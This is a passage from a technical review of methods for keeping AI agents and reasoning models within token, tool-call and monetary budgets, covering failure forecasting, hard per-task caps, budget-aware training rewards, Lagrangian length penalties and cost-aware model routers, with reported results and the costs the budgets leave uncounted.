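Even late warnings can save money. Ending a run as soon as the model predicts that success is impossible saves 28% (Opus) to 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs. It also stops some runs that would have succeeded, which lowers the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks fail at a cost of 10 units each. If stopping early saves half of that cost (200 units) but loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 67 units. The real saving is smaller because the reported figures exclude the tokens used for forecasts, which the agent must also make in successful runs.

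Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts in Sokoban. Training on example forecasts raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. After further reinforcement learning, 47% of the ranges it predicted contained the true cost, up from 10.5%. With similar training, the share was 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for money in Warehouse.

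Wider ranges contain the true cost more often but are less informative to the operator. More than 90% of ranges 1,000 tokens wide contained the true cost, but the error of their midpoints was 170%. Trained forecasters also kept only 17% to 36% of their score when the researchers moved them to a different environment.

### Hard caps on single tasks

Liu and colleagues tested agents on 765 tasks, each with a spending cap of 50 units and about 20 paid tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 units per call.

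GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 102.1 units per task without price information. When the prompt gave the prices and the amount spent so far, the average fell to 43.4. A bound of 50 on average cost would have held, but the agent still broke the per-task cap in 32.8% of tasks. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, averaged 38.1 units and broke the cap in 12.4% of tasks.

In both cases, the average is within the cap, but the positive violation described in the previous section keeps growing with the number of tasks. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this quantity hard violation.

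Liu and colleagues added a planner called INTENT to keep each task within its cap. When the agent proposes a tool call, INTENT simulates the rest of the task, assuming every call returns what the agent needs. It then allows for retries by dividing each call's price by its estimated probability of success, so a call that costs 10 and succeeds half the time counts as 20. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan so the agent can look for a cheaper one.

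With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks, compared with 30.9% when it only had price information. GPT-5 nano improved from 48.5% to 76.0%. Neither model ever exceeded the budget with INTENT, because it blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget, even if its simulations are inaccurate. Three other methods that enforced the budget never exceeded it either, but they solved 45% to 53% of tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, so the benefit of INTENT's planning is the additional tasks it solves.

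Li and colleagues also set hard caps, allowing 5, 10 or 20 tool calls per question and a limited number of written tokens. Their agent explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. After each step, the same language model estimates how much progress was made, which gives the branch a value $V$. When a fraction $r$ of the budget remains, the agent continues a branch with probability proportional to $V^{1/r}$. With two branches valued at 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the higher-valued one two thirds of the time at the start, but 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget is left.

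The baseline made independent attempts until the budget ran out, then took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-20B, the tree search gave exactly the right answer to 33.8% of questions with five tool calls. Voting scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty, so the tree search did about as well with a quarter of the budget. At the middle budget, a tree with randomly chosen branches scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for voting. Adding the value estimates raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and taking the remaining budget into account raised it to 38.8%.

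Li and colleagues also prove that their search reaches an answer with high probability if the budget is large enough, though the answer may be wrong. The required budget can be far larger than the ones they tested. For example, if the agent needs five good steps and has at least a 1% chance of choosing the right branch each time, their formula requires about 1,650 steps to guarantee at least a 95% chance of reaching an answer.

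Training can also teach an agent to keep to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the work used AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated apps by writing code. At every turn, the prompt includes the total and remaining budget, in tokens, steps or calls to the apps. Before this training, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%.

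The researchers compared eleven training objectives. One of the simplest gives a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the experiments, its success rate within budget was 3.3 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Stopping each training run at the cap left a gap of 7.6 points, perhaps because the agent then could not learn from overspending. A reward of −1 for any overspending generally made agents keep to the budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks and the gap was 6.0 points.

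The smallest gap, 2.9 points, came from a method that combines a fixed penalty for the size of an overrun with a learned penalty for overspending. The learned penalty is separate for each budget, so the agent can't make up for exceeding tight budgets by saving on generous ones. Each learned penalty rises if the agent exceeds the corresponding budget too often, so the method targets a limit on the probability of overspending rather than on expected cost.

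The better methods also worked with budgets not seen in training and on a different set of personal-assistant tasks. But no method kept agents within budget every time, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. Most comparisons use one training run per method, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 points may be due to chance.

### Training towards an average

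When the bound is on average cost, training can use a Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost that rises and falls with spending, as in the virtual-queue method. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use one to shorten the answers of reasoning models. For an allowed average of $B$ tokens, an answer with task reward $r$ and length $L$ earns

$$r-\lambda\,\max\Big(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\Big),$$

and after each batch of answers with average length $\bar L$, the price changes by

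$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\lambda$ has to stay between zero and a fixed ceiling. With $B=2{,}000$, a batch with one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 3,000 leaves the price unchanged, as do two answers of 2,000. The method therefore aims at an average and does not cap any single answer.

Penalising every token would follow the theory more closely, but it made answers collapse to a few words early in training, so LACONIC penalises only the tokens above $B$. This change can reduce reward. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with answers of at most $L_{\max}$ tokens, an idealised version of the method comes within $B/L_{\max}$ of the best possible success rate. Their values were $B = 2{,}000$ and $L_{\max} \approx 4{,}000$, which allows a loss of around 50 percentage points, although the measured losses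 were much smaller.

During training, the average length settled near the allowed value. On four sets of mathematics problems used for testing, it was higher:

| Allowed average in training | Average length on the tests | Excess | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 23% | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 38% | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 41% | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 64% | 47.1% |

The original model used 5,176 tokens on average and answered 51.1% correctly, so LACONIC cut the length by more than half with little loss of accuracy. But it didn't keep the average within the bound on new tasks. One likely reason is that the tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, while training allowed only about 4,000.

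Whether the model keeps to its budget also depends on the mix of tasks. With an allowed average of 2,000 tokens, it averaged 3,976 on competition problems from AIME 2024, 1,556 on the MATH benchmark, and 1,196 on tests of general knowledge and logic. A user with equal numbers of AIME and MATH problems would see an average of 2,766. The multiplier controls the average for the tasks used in training, so the average for another mix can be higher or lower.

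*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (October 2026) gives several problems one hard token budget instead of penalising each token. Unfinished problems earn nothing, so a long answer reduces the reward only if it leaves too little room for another answer. For example, if long answers to three problems leave no room for a fourth that the model would have solved with probability 0.8, the expected reward per problem falls by $0.8/4=0.2$. If all four answers fit, extra reasoning doesn't reduce the reward. The paper contrasts this with a fixed per-token penalty, which applies to every added token even when there is room for it.

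### Choosing which model to call

An operator can also control spending by choosing which model handles each request. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tests a router designed to get the best answers while keeping the average cost per request below a ceiling. It chooses among three models whose costs range from about \$0.00003 to \$0.015 per request. Like LACONIC, it raises a penalty on cost when recent spending is above the ceiling and lowers it otherwise. While the penalty is above zero, the router also excludes the most expensive models.

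To test the router, Taberner-Miller ran it on 1,824 stored prompts, cut the price of the most expensive model partway through, and later restored the original price. Average cost never rose above 1.04 times the ceiling in any one phase. A similar router without the adjustable price reached 5.5 times the ceiling after the price cut ended. Taberner-Miller notes that known convergence theorems don't cover the router, partly because it smooths recent costs and conditions can change, so the evidence that it keeps to the ceiling is experimental.

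*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops that learns a penalty on reasoning tokens to decide which requests need a reasoning model. It has the same limitation. The paper does not claim that the penalty converges to the right value, because the standard theory assumes a convex problem and the router is a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex.

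A ceiling per request also does not limit the total bill. At \$0.0019 per request, a million requests cost up to \$1,900 and two million up to \$3,800. To limit the total, Taberner-Miller suggests adding a token bucket, the kind of budget meter described in the previous section.

Qin and colleagues study routing when one fixed budget covers a series of tasks and service stops once spending reaches it. Their example shows why average cost is then a poor guide. A predictable model always costs 4 and succeeds 75% of the time. A risky model always succeeds, and it costs 1 four times in five and 9 otherwise. Its average cost is only 2.6, so it looks better on both cost and success rate.

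With a budget of 7.5, however, a single expensive call ends the service. If one or two tasks remain, the router should call the risky model first, because ending the service would lose few tasks. With three to six tasks left, it should start with the predictable model. For three tasks, this gives 2.55 expected successes, compared with 2.44 when starting with the risky model. With seven or more, it should start with the risky model again, because the 4 spent on one predictable call could cover several calls at 1. The best choice therefore depends on both the remaining budget and the number of remaining tasks, as in the budget problems that are hard to solve exactly.

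The router that Qin and colleagues propose therefore estimates a cautious upper limit for the cost of each call instead of an average. It balances this limit against the chance of success, giving cost a weight that depends on recent spending. With a budget of \$0.025, it solved 216 problems from the MATH500 benchmark and 85 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the best competing router solved 101 and 30. With a budget of \$0.30 on GPQA, it solved 242 questions for about \$0.30, only slightly more than the 235 that ParetoBandit solved for about \$0.26. The last call can still take spending over budget, because its exact cost is known only afterwards.

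Only three of these studies set a bound on average cost:

| Study | Resource | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens, turns, money, time or storage | None during the run, only forecasts |
| Liu and colleagues | Money for tools | Hard cap per task |
| Li and colleagues | Tool calls and written tokens | Hard cap per question |
| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, steps or app calls | Cap per task, stated in the prompt |
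| *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* | Tokens | Hard cap per group of problems |
| Qin and colleagues | Money for model calls | Hard cap for a series of tasks |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Tokens | Average over training problems |
| Taberner-Miller | Money for model calls | Average per request |
| *The Differential Reasoning Router* | Reasoning tokens | Average during training |

### Costs that the budgets left out

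An agent can keep to its budget and still use more of something that the budget doesn't count. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents with a budget of ten steps learned to make about 1.9 app calls per step. Agents with 32 steps made 1.5 to 1.6, and an agent trained only to succeed made about one. The agents were not evading the rules, because the prompt advised them to combine calls. Combining calls may also do the same work in fewer steps. But a limit on steps does little to control spending if the operator pays per call.

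INTENT reduced spending on tools partly by using more computation. With GPT-4.1 mini, it used 1.7 times as many tokens as the same model without price information, and with GPT-5 nano, 2.4 times as many. It used about three times as many tokens as agents that received only prices and running totals. Its cap doesn't include tokens, so whether INTENT saves money overall depends on how expensive the tools are compared with the model.

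Li and colleagues count only successful tool calls against the tool-call budget, so an agent whose searches keep failing uses none of it. The token limit still ends the run eventually, but if the supplier charges for failed calls, the bill could be much larger than you would expect from the tool-call budget.

In each case, the designers could also count the missing resource. This is harder for agents that learn to keep to a budget. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each resource and left managing several at once to future work.
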